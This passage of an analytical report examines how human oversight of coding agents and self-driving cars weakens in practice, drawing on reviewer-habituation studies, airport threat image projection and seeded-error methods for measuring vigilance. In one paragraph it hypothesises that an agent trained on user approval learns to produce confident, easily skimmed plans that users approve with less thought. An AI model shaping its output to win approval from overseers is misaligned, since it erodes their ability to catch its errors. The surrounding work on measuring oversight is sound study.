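Users also give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns, compared with about 5% for new users (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops). Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, arguing that overseers do not need to approve every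 action if they can intervene when it matters.

If people catch only 13.6% of dangerous commands by checking requests, abandoning those checks would increase the number that run by about 16%. Using the time saved to review the finished work more carefully might prevent more harm than the checks do.

But the rise in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users catch a larger share of errors. Users who approve each step can correct the agent by refusing its next request, while users who approve everything automatically have to interrupt it, so interruptions could rise without any change in attention. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, in which the agent makes more mistakes. As with California's disengagement reports, the number of corrections depends on both how often the system makes errors and what share of them people catch.

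Many interruptions also had nothing to do with errors. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents, though they often gave them small tasks that needed less watching. Intervening later works well for unreleased code, but it does not help if the agent has already deleted the only copy of a database.

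Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. An AI model looked for serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a company's live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison is less persuasive than it looks because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. If the system flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode. Users also choose their mode, and may choose differently for risky work.

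### What reviewers do on GitHub

Independent evidence comes mainly from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and work on it together. A contributor proposes changes in a "pull request", which other people can comment on, approve or send back before someone merges it into the project.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews of AI agents' pull requests by 400 people who had each done at least ten. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the share of approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% from reviewers' first tenth of reviews to their last. The median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time spent waiting in a queue, so it does not show that people spent longer reading.

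Yu and colleagues think that habituation under a growing workload best explains these changes. They point out that approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But if the agents had improved, approvals would also rise only for the agents' code, and reviewers would have less to comment on.

The researchers tried to separate a reviewer's experience from the calendar date, and found that approvals rose with experience. The effect of experience is hard to isolate because experience and date increase together, and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found that the effect remained after accounting for the size of each change, but a change's size doesn't show how good it is. Without knowing how many approved changes were wrong, nobody can tell whether reviewers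 were missing more errors.

Other evidence suggests that oversight has improved. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that over half of agents' merged pull requests had received no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, the usual figure for human-written code. But for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person to examine the code was the developer who had used the agent, while 21.5% of human-written pull requests had no independent reviewer. Agents' code therefore gets either more or less independent review than human code, depending on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer.

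The measured review rate also depends on which projects are included. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests from agents. But in projects where the data also included human-written pull requests, 71% of the agents' pull requests received a review, compared with 65% of the human ones. About 30% of each kind had at least one human reviewer.

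However, about 26% of the human reviewers' comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, compared with 2% of comments on human-written ones. Developers may also read code without leaving any record on GitHub.

In two other datasets, people did scrutinize agents' work. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. In *Coding Agent Interactions From Real Users in the Wild* (2026), developers who had volunteered their records pushed back against the agent in 44% of turns and kept only 44% of the code it wrote. However, these reviewers may also have had more errors to correct, since agents' code in the second dataset introduced more security vulnerabilities than human-written code.

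Evidence on how many defects reach users is thinner. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which tracks engineering work for companies. Developers became more productive with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than productivity. More bugs per developer are to be expected if each developer produces more code. The rise in incidents per pull request is more concerning, but worse code, larger changes or poorer review could have caused it.

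### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that users begin to approve an agent's work by habit, because they have to pursue their own goals while judging an agent that produces more material than they can read. They also argue that users who do less of the work themselves lose the skills needed to judge it, or never acquire them. The paper draws on existing research and contains no new experiments.

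If a company treats users' approval as a sign of success when training its agent, the agent may learn to produce confident plans that are easy to skim. Users would approve these with even less thought, and their approvals would feed into the next round of training.

The experiments support the claim about habitual approval better than the claim about lost skill. Skilled programmers caught more silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*, and one interviewee felt that their coding had become rusty. But frequent users of agents did no worse than other participants, though a study of 36 people could easily miss a modest effect. The training loop is still a hypothesis, but it is more plausible given Kaufman and colleagues' finding that poor explanations made programmers more confident without making them more accurate.

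Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. Agarwal and colleagues found that unreviewed merges fell, which is some evidence that people are adapting, at least in whether they look at the code.

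The paper proposes six kinds of remedy. They have some support, but much of it is indirect:

| Remedy | Example | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's | An experiment published in 2021 found that making people think first can reduce overreliance on AI advice |
| Fewer, larger decisions | The agent submits a batch of related changes together | Users reject far more plans than single actions, but for different reasons |
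| Monitoring the reviewer | The employer plants known errors or looks for falling review times | Planted errors revealed misses that confidence ratings did not |
| Training | Programmers regularly work without AI | Better programmers caught more defects, which doesn't show that practice would help |
| Breaks and rotation | Reviewers alternate between tasks | A break restored performance on Mackworth's clock, a much simpler task |
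| Roles and incentives | Someone other than the agent's user approves the work | Many agents' pull requests lack an independent reviewer, but that doesn't show how many more errors one would catch |

Some of these remedies have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to score well on whatever is measured. They also cite early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Friction also slows work down, so a team that adopted agents to work faster may remove it.

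### From expert reviewers to a busy team

Suppose a company tests a coding agent with expert reviewers who have time to read every change, and the reviewers correct many errors. The trial would show that skilled people can catch those errors. If the company records each correction, it would also have a lower bound on the agent's error rate and a list of mistakes to expect.

If outside experts caught a trap planted in an agent's code, that would not show that a busy team could do the same. The team may include less skilled programmers, let developers approve work from their own agents, and switch off the agents' requests for permission. Its reviewers may also have a queue of other changes waiting and no reason to suspect a trap in this one. On the other hand, unlike an outside expert, they may know about a billing rule that nobody wrote down, and they will have to deal with the consequences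 if the code fails.

Code can still contain defects when the experts in a trial report that none remain. Even the advanced programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* missed 43% of the silent defects, and the researchers knew this only because they had planted the defects. A company that relied on its reviewers' own reports would have counted the defective code as correct.

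## Calculating how much to discount a result obtained with careful overseers

If ordinary users will be less careful than the overseers in a test, a developer should expect more harm in deployment than the test showed. How much more follows from the formula harm rate = error rate × miss rate. If the system makes errors equally often in both settings, dividing the formula for deployment by the formula for testing removes the error rate:

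harm rate in deployment = harm rate in testing × (miss rate in deployment ÷ miss rate in testing)

The fraction in brackets is the miss-rate ratio. Discounting a test result means multiplying its harm rate by this ratio.

The ratio is most sensitive to a fall in the catch rate when the overseers in the test were very good. A fall from 99% to 90% increases harm tenfold, whereas a fall from 60% to 51%, also nine percentage points, increases it by less than a quarter.

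### The most that inattention can cost

Overseers can't miss more than 100% of errors, so the ratio can't exceed one divided by the miss rate in testing. If overseers caught 99% of errors in the test, harm could increase up to a hundredfold. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed only 39% of silent defects, so less careful reviewers could increase harm by a factor of at most 1.6. At this limit, the harm rate equals the error rate, as it would without oversight.

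Google's figures for 2014 and 2015 allow a rough estimate of that limit. Its test drivers prevented 13 collisions, according to simulations, in 424,331 miles, which is about one per 32,600 miles, or 31 per million.

| Overseer's catch rate | Collisions per million miles | Miles per collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (nobody watching) | 31 | 33,000 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 326,000 |
| 99% | 0.31 | 3.3 million |

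According to Brad Templeton's *Safety Drivers for Robocars* (2018), human drivers have about one accident reported to police per 500,000 miles and one injury accident per 2 million. Google's car would crash more than once per 500,000 miles if its overseer caught 90% of the car's errors, but less than once per 2 million miles if the overseer caught 99%. The comparison is loose because some of the simulated collisions may have been minor bumps.

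The catch rates in the table are hypothetical, and the collision rates depend on several assumptions. Google's simulator must have predicted all 13 collisions correctly, and the test drivers must not have missed other errors that could have caused a collision. Users have to run the same software on similar roads, be equally likely to catch every kind of error, and never cause a crash by taking over. Even if these assumptions hold, 13 collisions is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval runs from one dangerous error per 19,000 miles to one per 61,000.

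The collisions in the table would add to those that no overseer could prevent. Dixit and colleagues list nine accidents for Google's cars, or 21 per million miles, and in six of them the car was standing still. If all nine were unavoidable, the total would be 21.5 crashes per million miles with a 99% catch rate and 24.3 with a 90% catch rate. The drop from 99% to 90% would make collisions caused by the car's errors ten times as common, but it would raise total crashes by only 13%, which a company could easily attribute to chance. Multiplying the whole crash rate by ten would also be misleading, since the tenfold ratio applies only to harms that an overseer could have prevented.

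### When a better system has a less watchful overseer

Suppose an update makes errors ten times rarer, and users relax so much that their catch rate falls from 99% to 90%. If there were 100 errors before the update, users missed one, and it caused harm. There are now ten errors and users still miss one, so the update has not improved safety.

How likely this is depends on how quickly attention falls as errors become rarer. One simple way to model it is to suppose that the miss rate rises as a power of the rarity of errors:

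miss rate ∝ (error rate)^(−k), so harm rate ∝ (error rate)^(1−k)

If k is 0, attention doesn't depend on reliability, and cutting errors tenfold cuts harm tenfold. If k is 1, the loss of attention cancels the whole improvement. If k is above 1, a more reliable system does more harm.

The experiments on rare targets give some idea of k, although nobody in them was overseeing a machine. In Wolfe's baggage-screening experiment, misses rose from 7% to 30% when targets became 50 times rarer, so k was about 0.37. In the video surveillance simulation it was about 0.23. At these values, making errors ten times rarer would reduce harm by a factor of four to six. The baggage-screening game gives a less reassuring estimate. Players missed 8% of the more common items and 73% of the rarest, which were at least 6.7 times less frequent, so k could have been as high as 1.2. But the rare items were different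 objects and may have been harder to spot.

The power law must also break down eventually, because the miss rate stops rising at 100%. Once people have stopped watching altogether, any further improvement in the system reduces harm in full. The most dangerous stage may therefore come in the middle, as in this invented example:

| Errors per million miles | Miss rate | Harms per million miles |
|---|---|---|
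| 100 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 | 10% | 1 |
| 5 | 30% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 |

*Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) calls this middle stage a "valley of degraded supervision". It argues that a company making the case that its road tests are safe must consider how well its drivers can supervise a car that fails as often as the one being tested. Supervision should therefore become stricter as a prototype matures, until the car is nearly safe enough to drive alone. Uber instead reduced supervision by removing the second person from its cars.

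Templeton similarly argues that cruise control is safe partly because drivers must correct it every few miles. Uber's prototype reportedly needed help about every 13 miles, while Google had once reported a figure of 80,000 miles. A miss rate measured at one of these reliability levels would be a poor guide to the miss rate at the other.

### Errors that are hard for people as well

*Safety Drivers for Robocars* treats the car's errors and the driver's as roughly independent. They might even offset each other, since the car may err more in complicated situations, where drivers pay more attention. But some conditions make both more likely to err. In the Tempe crash, the software kept misclassifying Herzberg, and she may also have been hard for a person to see on a dark road.

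Suppose 90 of a car's 100 errors are obvious and the overseer misses 0.1% of them, while the other ten are hard to notice and the overseer misses 20%. The expected number of harms is 2.09, nearly all from the hard-to-notice errors. Now suppose engineers fix 80 of the obvious errors. This cuts errors by 80% but expected harms by only 4%, to 2.01. The overall catch rate drops from 98% to 90%, although the overseer is as vigilant as before.

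A developer should therefore estimate error rates and miss rates separately for each kind of error, at least for those that differ most. A fuller formula would also allow for how bad each harm is and for harm that overseers cause themselves:

harm = sum over kinds of error of (error rate × miss rate × severity) + needless interventions × average harm from each

The last term can favour ordinary users. Suppose every missed error causes a crash, as does one in every 1,000 needless takeovers. Test drivers who catch 99 of 100 errors and take over needlessly 1,000 times would have two crashes. Owners who catch 95 of the errors and take over needlessly 100 times would average 5.1. Harm would be 2.6 times as high with owners, although they miss five times as many errors.

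Severity matters because overseers often respond late rather than not at all. At the braking rate police measured in Tempe, a driver going 44 miles per hour who brakes half a second too late to stop for a pedestrian would hit the pedestrian at about 30 miles per hour. Scoring responses only as catches or misses would either hide this serious injury or treat the late response as equal to never braking, so the developer should record how late each response was.

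Users also choose what to use the system for, which changes the error rate. The harm rate then changes by the product of two ratios:

change in harm = (error rate in deployment ÷ error rate in testing) × miss-rate ratio

If owners use a car only on roads where it errs a third as often, they could miss three times as large a share of its errors without increasing harm. The error rate could also rise, for example if an owner who began on highways starts using the system on local streets. The two ratios aren't independent, since easy roads give drivers less reason to watch.

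### Two misses in fifty

A developer can estimate a miss rate with seeded errors, which are errors placed on purpose in the work that overseers review. Suppose the overseers in a test miss two of 50, or 4%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%. If users in deployment then miss six of 50, or 12%, the miss-rate ratio is 3, but its approximate 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 14, so the users could be more vigilant than the test overseers or could be missing errors at 14 times their rate.

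The precision of the ratio depends mainly on the number of misses, and careful overseers produce few of them. With true miss rates of 4% and 12%, a developer would need about 250 seeded errors in each setting to estimate the ratio to within a factor of two. If the overseers in the test miss 1%, the developer needs 1,000 seeded errors to expect ten misses. If they miss none, the ratio is undefined, and the developer can only put an upper limit on their miss rate, which is about 6% for 50 seeded errors.

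Ratios from other fields can't substitute for the missing one. Radiologists' miss rates differed by a factor of 1.6 with and without computer-aided detection, and by about two between Swedish screening and a reader study. But the lower miss rate was 10% in the first comparison and 19% in the second, and a miss rate can't exceed 100%, so the ratios could not have been higher than about ten and five. For a test driver who misses 1%, the ratio could be as high as 100.

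A developer is therefore better off presenting a range of scenarios than multiplying by one invented factor. For Google's car, the range might include drivers as good as the best plausible test drivers, owners who catch 90% of errors, and nobody watching. The developer should explain why each scenario could happen, citing, for example, eye-tracking data from a pilot or a known difference in training. The developer should also repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest plausible error rates, because uncertainty about errors adds to the uncertainty about how vigilant people will be.

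### Multipliers from nuclear control rooms

Since the 1970s, nuclear engineers have used human reliability analysis to estimate how working conditions affect human error. SPAR-H, a simple version developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, starts with a 1% chance of error for tasks that involve noticing or deciding something, and 0.1% for simple actions such as pressing a switch. The analyst then multiplies that chance by a factor for each of eight conditions, including stress, training and fitness for duty.

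*SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) includes boredom, distraction and overconfidence under fitness for duty, so the method can account for complacency.

Consider a company that tests a coding agent with expert reviewers and then gives it to a busy team. For the experts, SPAR-H multiplies the chance of missing an error by 0.5 for high experience. For the team, the factors might be 10 for low experience, 5 for degraded fitness and 2 for high stress, which includes excessive workload:

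experts: 1% × 0.5 = 0.5%

busy team: 1% × 10 × 5 × 2 = 100%

Multiplying probabilities like this can easily produce a result above 100%, so the method has a correction. If p is the starting probability and F is the product of the factors, then:

corrected probability = pF ÷ (p(F − 1) + 1)

For the team, this gives 50%. The correction amounts to multiplying the odds of an error instead of its probability. A 1% probability is odds of 1 to 99, and multiplying those by a hundred gives 100 to 99, or about even. Multiplying odds is also a sensible way to carry a discount from one setting to another, because the resulting probability can never exceed 100%.

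On these figures, the team would miss 100 times as many errors as the experts, and SPAR-H's factors for experience alone imply a ratio of 20. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners missed only 1.9 times as many silent defects as advanced programmers (83% versus 43%), and the advanced programmers missed far more than the 0.5% predicted for experts. Even the beginners' odds of missing a defect were only 6.5 times as high. Both groups were very small, but neither SPAR-H's starting probability nor its factor for experience seems to carry over from control rooms to code review.

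The origins of the factors also call for caution. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces the factor of 2 for high stress directly to a 1983 handbook of human error rates. The factor of 5 for degraded fitness is slightly higher than the one in another method, which drew on a database of errors. But the credits for good conditions that the developers added in 1999 rest on expert judgement, with no direct link to data. Boring and Blackman also acknowledge that the effects may not multiply in reality and that the conditions may not be independent.

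Researchers have tested SPAR-H and similar methods against the performance of real control room crews. In an international study, teams of analysts predicted how often crews would fail at various tasks in two types of simulated emergency, and 14 licensed crews then attempted the tasks. Even without the highest and lowest predictions for each task, the estimates differed by a factor of 30 to 100 in one type of emergency and about ten in the other. The analysts generally predicted higher failure rates for the hardest tasks, but many still underestimated how often crews would fail at them.

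In a follow-up study in the United States, most estimates for a task spanned a factor of about 10 to 30, and those for the easiest task spanned a factor of about 1,000. Teams using SPAR-H agreed with each other somewhat less than teams using several other methods did, but this is weak evidence because only two or three teams used each method. The US regulator has since developed another method, IDHEAS-ECA, and funded Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate its technical basis.

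These results suggest that human reliability analysis can help identify which deployment conditions are most likely to weaken oversight. It is much less suitable for deciding whether the miss-rate ratio is 3 or 30.

The method's treatment of second checkers may be more useful than its factors. Whaley and colleagues warn that a checker who knows and trusts the first person may well repeat the same error. If two people each miss 5% of errors independently, both miss only 0.25%. Under the standard formula for moderate dependence, the second person misses about 19% of the errors the first missed, so both miss 0.93%. A company that tested with two independent reviewers and deployed with two colleagues who trust each other could see nearly four times as many misses, even if each person working alone was as good as before.

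### Efficacy and effectiveness

Medicine distinguishes efficacy, which is how well a treatment works under ideal conditions, from effectiveness, which is how well it works in ordinary use. A test with hand-picked, closely supervised overseers measures something like efficacy, and the discount is used to estimate effectiveness from that result.

The gap between perfect and typical use varies widely among contraceptives. According to standard American estimates, about 0.3% of women who take the pill exactly as directed become pregnant within a year, compared with 7% of typical users. For the copper intrauterine device, the figures are 0.6% and 0.8%. The pill's failure rate is about 23 times as high in typical use, but the rate is only 1.3 times as high for the device, which needs almost nothing from the user once it is in place. The same reasoning suggests discounting a test result heavily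 if a car needs its driver to watch the road all day, and only slightly if it brakes reliably by itself.

No standard factor converts efficacy into effectiveness. Researchers can measure effectiveness in ordinary use by running a pragmatic trial, with typical patients and doctors under normal working conditions. The Swedish trial of AI in breast screening was closer to a pragmatic trial than a reader study is. The equivalent for a supervised driving system would be a trial that follows ordinary owners until the novelty wears off.

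Statisticians have also developed formal methods for carrying a result from one population to another. The simplest is to measure the miss rate separately for each type of overseer, and then weight the results by how common each type will be in deployment:

miss rate in deployment = sum over types of (miss rate of that type in testing × share of that type in deployment)

Suppose a company tests its agent with advanced programmers only, but its own team is 20% beginners, 60% intermediate and 20% advanced. At the miss rates reported in *Looks Fine to Me*, the team would miss 0.2 × 83% + 0.6 × 61% + 0.2 × 43%, or about 62% of silent defects. This is 1.4 times the 43% that the advanced group alone would miss.

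The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, who call this problem transportability, have worked out more generally when such a calculation is possible. The weighting works only if it covers every difference between the two settings that affects the miss rate. It can correct for differences in skill if people of every skill level took part in the test. But if the researchers observed everyone in the test, they can't use weighting to estimate how people behave unobserved. Nor can they use it to estimate the effect of habits that take a year to develop if the test lasted a month.

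### Objections to discounting

Leaving the test result unadjusted assumes a miss-rate ratio of 1. A company may object that any discount is arbitrary because nobody has measured the ratio for its product, but there is no more evidence for a ratio of 1. The lack of a measurement is a good reason not to settle on a single number.

One way to avoid choosing a ratio is to calculate how low the catch rate could fall before the decision changed. Suppose a regulator would accept Google's car if its errors caused no more than two collisions per million miles. The car makes 31 dangerous errors per million miles, so users would have to catch at least 93.5% of them. Given the uncertainty in Google's 13 collisions, the required rate could be anywhere from 88% to 96%. The company and the regulator can then argue about whether users are likely to reach that level, and collect evidence on it.

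Car engineers already make judgements of this kind. ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electronics in cars, grades hazards partly by how easily people can avoid harm. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* explains that in the class called C2, at least 90% of drivers or other people in traffic can usually avoid it. The next easier class begins at 99%, so C2 covers a tenfold range of failure rates, from 1% to 10%. However, these figures measure the share of people who could avoid harm, not the share of errors that one person catches over months of use.

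Another objection is that a discount may count the same risk twice. This is a real danger when an analyst multiplies several factors. For example, the analyst might multiply the miss rate by 4 because errors are rare and by 3 for complacency, for a combined factor of 12. But people become complacent largely because errors are rare, so both factors may describe the same lapses. Whaley and colleagues advise counting two conditions separately only if each affects performance in its own right, not as a side effect of the other.

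Results from ordinary users also shouldn't be discounted for those users' carelessness. Tesla's collision rates for North American owners, for example, already reflect how careful those owners are, so adjusting the rates upward because owners are less careful than engineers would count the same effect twice. An adjustment would make sense only for something the data don't cover, such as owners becoming more complacent later.

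People may sometimes be more attentive in ordinary use than in testing, as the radiologists in Gur's study may have been. The miss-rate ratio can therefore be below 1, so the range of scenarios should include such values where there is evidence for them.

But when overseers in a test catch 99 of 100 errors, better oversight can prevent at most one more harm, while worse oversight can allow up to 99 more. Suppose that users are equally likely to miss a fifth as many errors as the test overseers or five times as many. The developer should then expect 2.6 times as much harm as in the test, the average of the two ratios, even without knowing whether users will be more or less vigilant.

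## Measuring vigilance before and after rollout

To calculate a miss-rate ratio, a developer needs catch rates from both the test and ordinary use, measured in the same way. The developer can measure both by planting errors in the work ("seeded errors"), as airports do every day.

### False guns in real bags

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of passengers' bags and decide within seconds which ones to search. Threat image projection (TIP) is software that inserts a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real bag. If the screener reports the threat, the software reveals that the threat was false. If the screener clears the bag, the software records a miss. A screener's catch rate is the share of these false threats that the screener reports.

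*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) puts the usual rate at one false threat in every 25 to 100 bags. A screener needs to see about 100 false threats before the score reaches a reliability of 0.7, which roughly means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between screeners. If 2% of bags contain a false threat, that takes 5,000 bags.

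GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a review by the audit agency of the US Congress, explains that American screeners whose scores fall below a secret monthly target must retrain. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, also uses the scores to replace false threats that nearly everyone catches with harder ones. This keeps screeners challenged, but a falling catch rate could then reflect harder images. A developer who wants to compare catch rates over time should keep some planted errors at the same difficulty.

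The records were also incomplete. In 2013 nearly 14% of American airports sent no TIP results to TSA, partly because the software didn't work with some new X-ray machines and stayed off for long periods. GAO recommended that TSA collect complete results and has since marked that recommendation as implemented.

At one European airport, screeners caught 88% of the fake threats inserted into X-ray images of baggage. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners there to rate 600 of these images. They judged 34% unrealistic because the threat seemed to pass through another object, lay at an odd angle, or was somewhere no terrorist would have put it. One of these images showed a gun on top of a small purse.

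If screeners had caught every unrealistic image, they would have caught only 82% of the realistic ones:

(88 − 34) ÷ (100 − 34) = 82%

The miss rate for realistic threats would then be 18% instead of 12%. The true effect is probably smaller, because the raters had an hour of instruction on what to look for and far more time than they get at a checkpoint. The problem was also mostly confined to loose items in trays, where 65% of images seemed unrealistic, compared with 8% for bags.

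A catch rate also means little without the number of false alarms, since a screener who searched every bag would catch everything. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, told 31 screeners to flag bags more readily. The usual measure of sensitivity, d′, then fell, although the screeners' ability had presumably not changed. A different measure stayed constant:

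dₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × (z(catch rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate))

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations. The evidence that screeners see varies more for bags with threats than for harmless bags, because some threats are much easier to spot than others. The ratio s allows for this, and was set at 0.6. In this invented example, a screener becomes more willing to flag bags but no better at judging them:

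| | Threats caught | Harmless bags flagged | d′ | dₐ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 2.22 |
| After | 89% | 15% | 2.24 | 2.22 |

The screener would appear to have improved if judged by catch rate alone, but to have worsened if judged by d′.

### Testers who try to get through

In a covert test, someone tries to carry a fake weapon or bomb through an airport checkpoint. ABC News reported in 2015 that TSA staff had failed 67 of 70 such tests. John Roth, the inspector general responsible for the tests, told the Senate that auditors without special training had carried them out at eight airports, with consistent results at all of them. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cites a source who put the failure rate in a later round at around 80%.

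A covert test measures whether a whole checkpoint works, while TIP measures how well one screener spots threats in X-ray images of bags. So these figures don't show that screeners who catch 88% of false threats would catch only 4% of real ones. In the 2015 tests, the auditors hid the items on their bodies, so the X-ray images of bags were irrelevant. Roth blamed the equipment and the procedures as well as human error.

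A more useful comparison comes from 40 American airports where local TSA staff had been running covert tests. In 2015 TSA brought in a contractor to run the same kind of test, and screeners did worse. TSA suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Officials at seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't know, and some used new recruits or FBI staff. According to Defense Daily, TSA officials had circulated the methods of a covert test and a description of one of the testers in 2006.

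Over the next six months, the gap between the contractor's results and the local ones narrowed, though its size is classified. TSA attributed this to better communication with the airports, but screeners may also have learned to recognise the contractor's testers.

Outside examiners can be more lenient than internal ones. When TSA employees took over scoring screeners' annual skills tests from a contractor in 2010, pass rates fell because the employees allowed less flexibility. A developer should therefore have the same people, or at least people following the same rules, measure the catch rate before and after rollout.

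### How planted errors change the overseer

Planting errors makes errors more common, so the prevalence effect can raise the catch rate. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) measured this with students searching for letters on a screen. In one experiment, 81 students looked for a T or an O, both rare. Some blocks included extra trials that always contained a target, which was one letter in 80% of those trials and the other in 20%.

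The extra trials raised the catch rate for the ordinary targets from 68.7% to 74.4%. Detection of the letter that the researchers had planted more often rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while the change for the other letter, from 66.9% to 69.9%, could have been due to chance. The extra trials helped even when students got no feedback on them, so they probably helped mainly by making targets seem more common.

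If a developer plants errors during a test and stops at rollout, the test will overstate how vigilant users are after rollout. If the developer keeps planting them at the same rate, the measurement remains valid, and users probably also catch more real errors. But this improvement may be limited to the kinds of errors the developer thought to plant. A team that gets used to finding planted billing mistakes may be no better at spotting a security hole.

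A developer could estimate how planting errors affects vigilance by giving different groups of users planted errors at different rates. If users catch 90% of planted errors when one item in 25 contains one, 85% at one in 50 and 80% at one in 100, the catch rate for real errors, which are rarer still, is probably below 80%. The developer could also test whether users can recognise planted errors by mixing them with real errors from the past and asking a separate group to tell them apart.

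### Trials closer to ordinary use

Trial participants should resemble the people who will use the system, including those who would never volunteer for a study. They should get only the training that customers will get and do their normal amount of work.

European rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, a limit that probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance. In a laboratory experiment by Buser and colleagues, screeners maintained their performance for a full hour, with or without breaks. The team then followed screeners at a European airport for four months as they worked sessions of up to an hour in a separate room. These screeners' catch rate fell over a session only when they were inspecting many images per minute, so a trial at a comfortable pace would have missed the decline.

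The measurement should be as unobtrusive as possible. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which filming people as they searched improved their detection overall. In their own eye-tracking experiment, students were far more accurate than in the researchers' earlier experiments, even though they had twice as many letters to search. The researchers suspect that the equipment made students try harder. A developer can avoid some of this effect by telling users that it will plant errors sometime in the coming year, without saying when, and by relying on records that the system already keeps.

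A trial must also last long enough for habits to form. Mueller and colleagues followed new Autopilot drivers for a month and still could not tell whether the drivers' behaviour had settled. A developer could continue the trial until the catch rate has stopped changing for several months, instead of fixing the length in advance.

Measuring vigilance with planted defects is slow if they are planted at a realistic rate. Suppose a company has 50 programmers who each review 20 of an AI agent's changes per week, and plants a defect in one change out of 100. It would take 25 weeks to plant the 250 defects needed to compare two catch rates even roughly. Planting a defect in one change out of ten would take under three weeks, but each programmer would then see about two planted defects a week and might come to expect them.

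Finally, a trial needs a comparison group. The company could randomly assign half of its teams to the conditions of the original test, with extra training, plenty of time and the knowledge that someone is scoring them, while the other half works as usual. If both groups review the same agent's work and face the same planted defects, the ratio of their miss rates estimates how much the test conditions improved the original result. The teams should not swap conditions halfway through, because they could carry over habits from the first condition.

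### Measuring misses without causing harm

A planted error must be harmless even if the overseer misses it, because a developer can't ethically let a real hazardous error through just to see whether anyone notices. False threats at airports are harmless because there is no real gun. Anthropic likewise changed only the text of the request when it tested whether people would approve dangerous commands. A hospital could insert old scans with known cancers into a radiologist's queue, as long as none ended up in a current patient's file.

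Planted errors still take time away from real work. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested one way to make up for this. In Australian breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third decides if they disagree. Chen and Howe's plan used one initial reader instead of two and filled the time saved with extra images that always contained a tumour. Students who tried a simplified version caught more targets but also raised more false alarms, and did not convincingly improve at telling targets from non-targets. A hospital that adopted this plan could measure vigilance but would lose an independent reader for each mammogram.

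Consent is another constraint. Chen and Howe told participants about the extra images because they thought it would be impossible to deceive professional radiologists in a clinic. But overseers can agree to have cases planted without knowing which ones they are.

Another option is a hidden second check, in which someone examines a random sample of the same work before it can do any harm. The overseer doesn't know which items are in the sample. The second checker corrects any errors that the overseer missed, and the comparison gives a catch rate for real errors:

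catch rate ≈ errors that both found ÷ all errors that the second checker found

If the second checker finds 40 errors and the overseer had caught 28 of them, the overseer's estimated catch rate is 70%. That estimate will be too high if both people tend to overlook the same errors, as earlier experiments cited by Chen and Howe suggest. If the second checker missed another 20 errors and the overseer caught only six of those, the true catch rate would be 34 out of 60, or 57%. Planted errors avoid this problem because the developer knows about all of them, but a second check covers mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

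A second check works well for code and scans, where hours or days pass before an error does harm, but it is much harder to arrange in a moving car. Researchers can make a car's automation fail in a simulator or on a closed track, where drivers know they are in a study. They can also record where drivers look on public roads. Neither method alone measures how often drivers catch failures in ordinary driving.

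### Expanding in stages

A developer can release a system to a few users first and expand the release only if those users remain vigilant. California grants permits for self-driving cars in similar stages, but it counts miles driven instead of measuring how often drivers catch errors.

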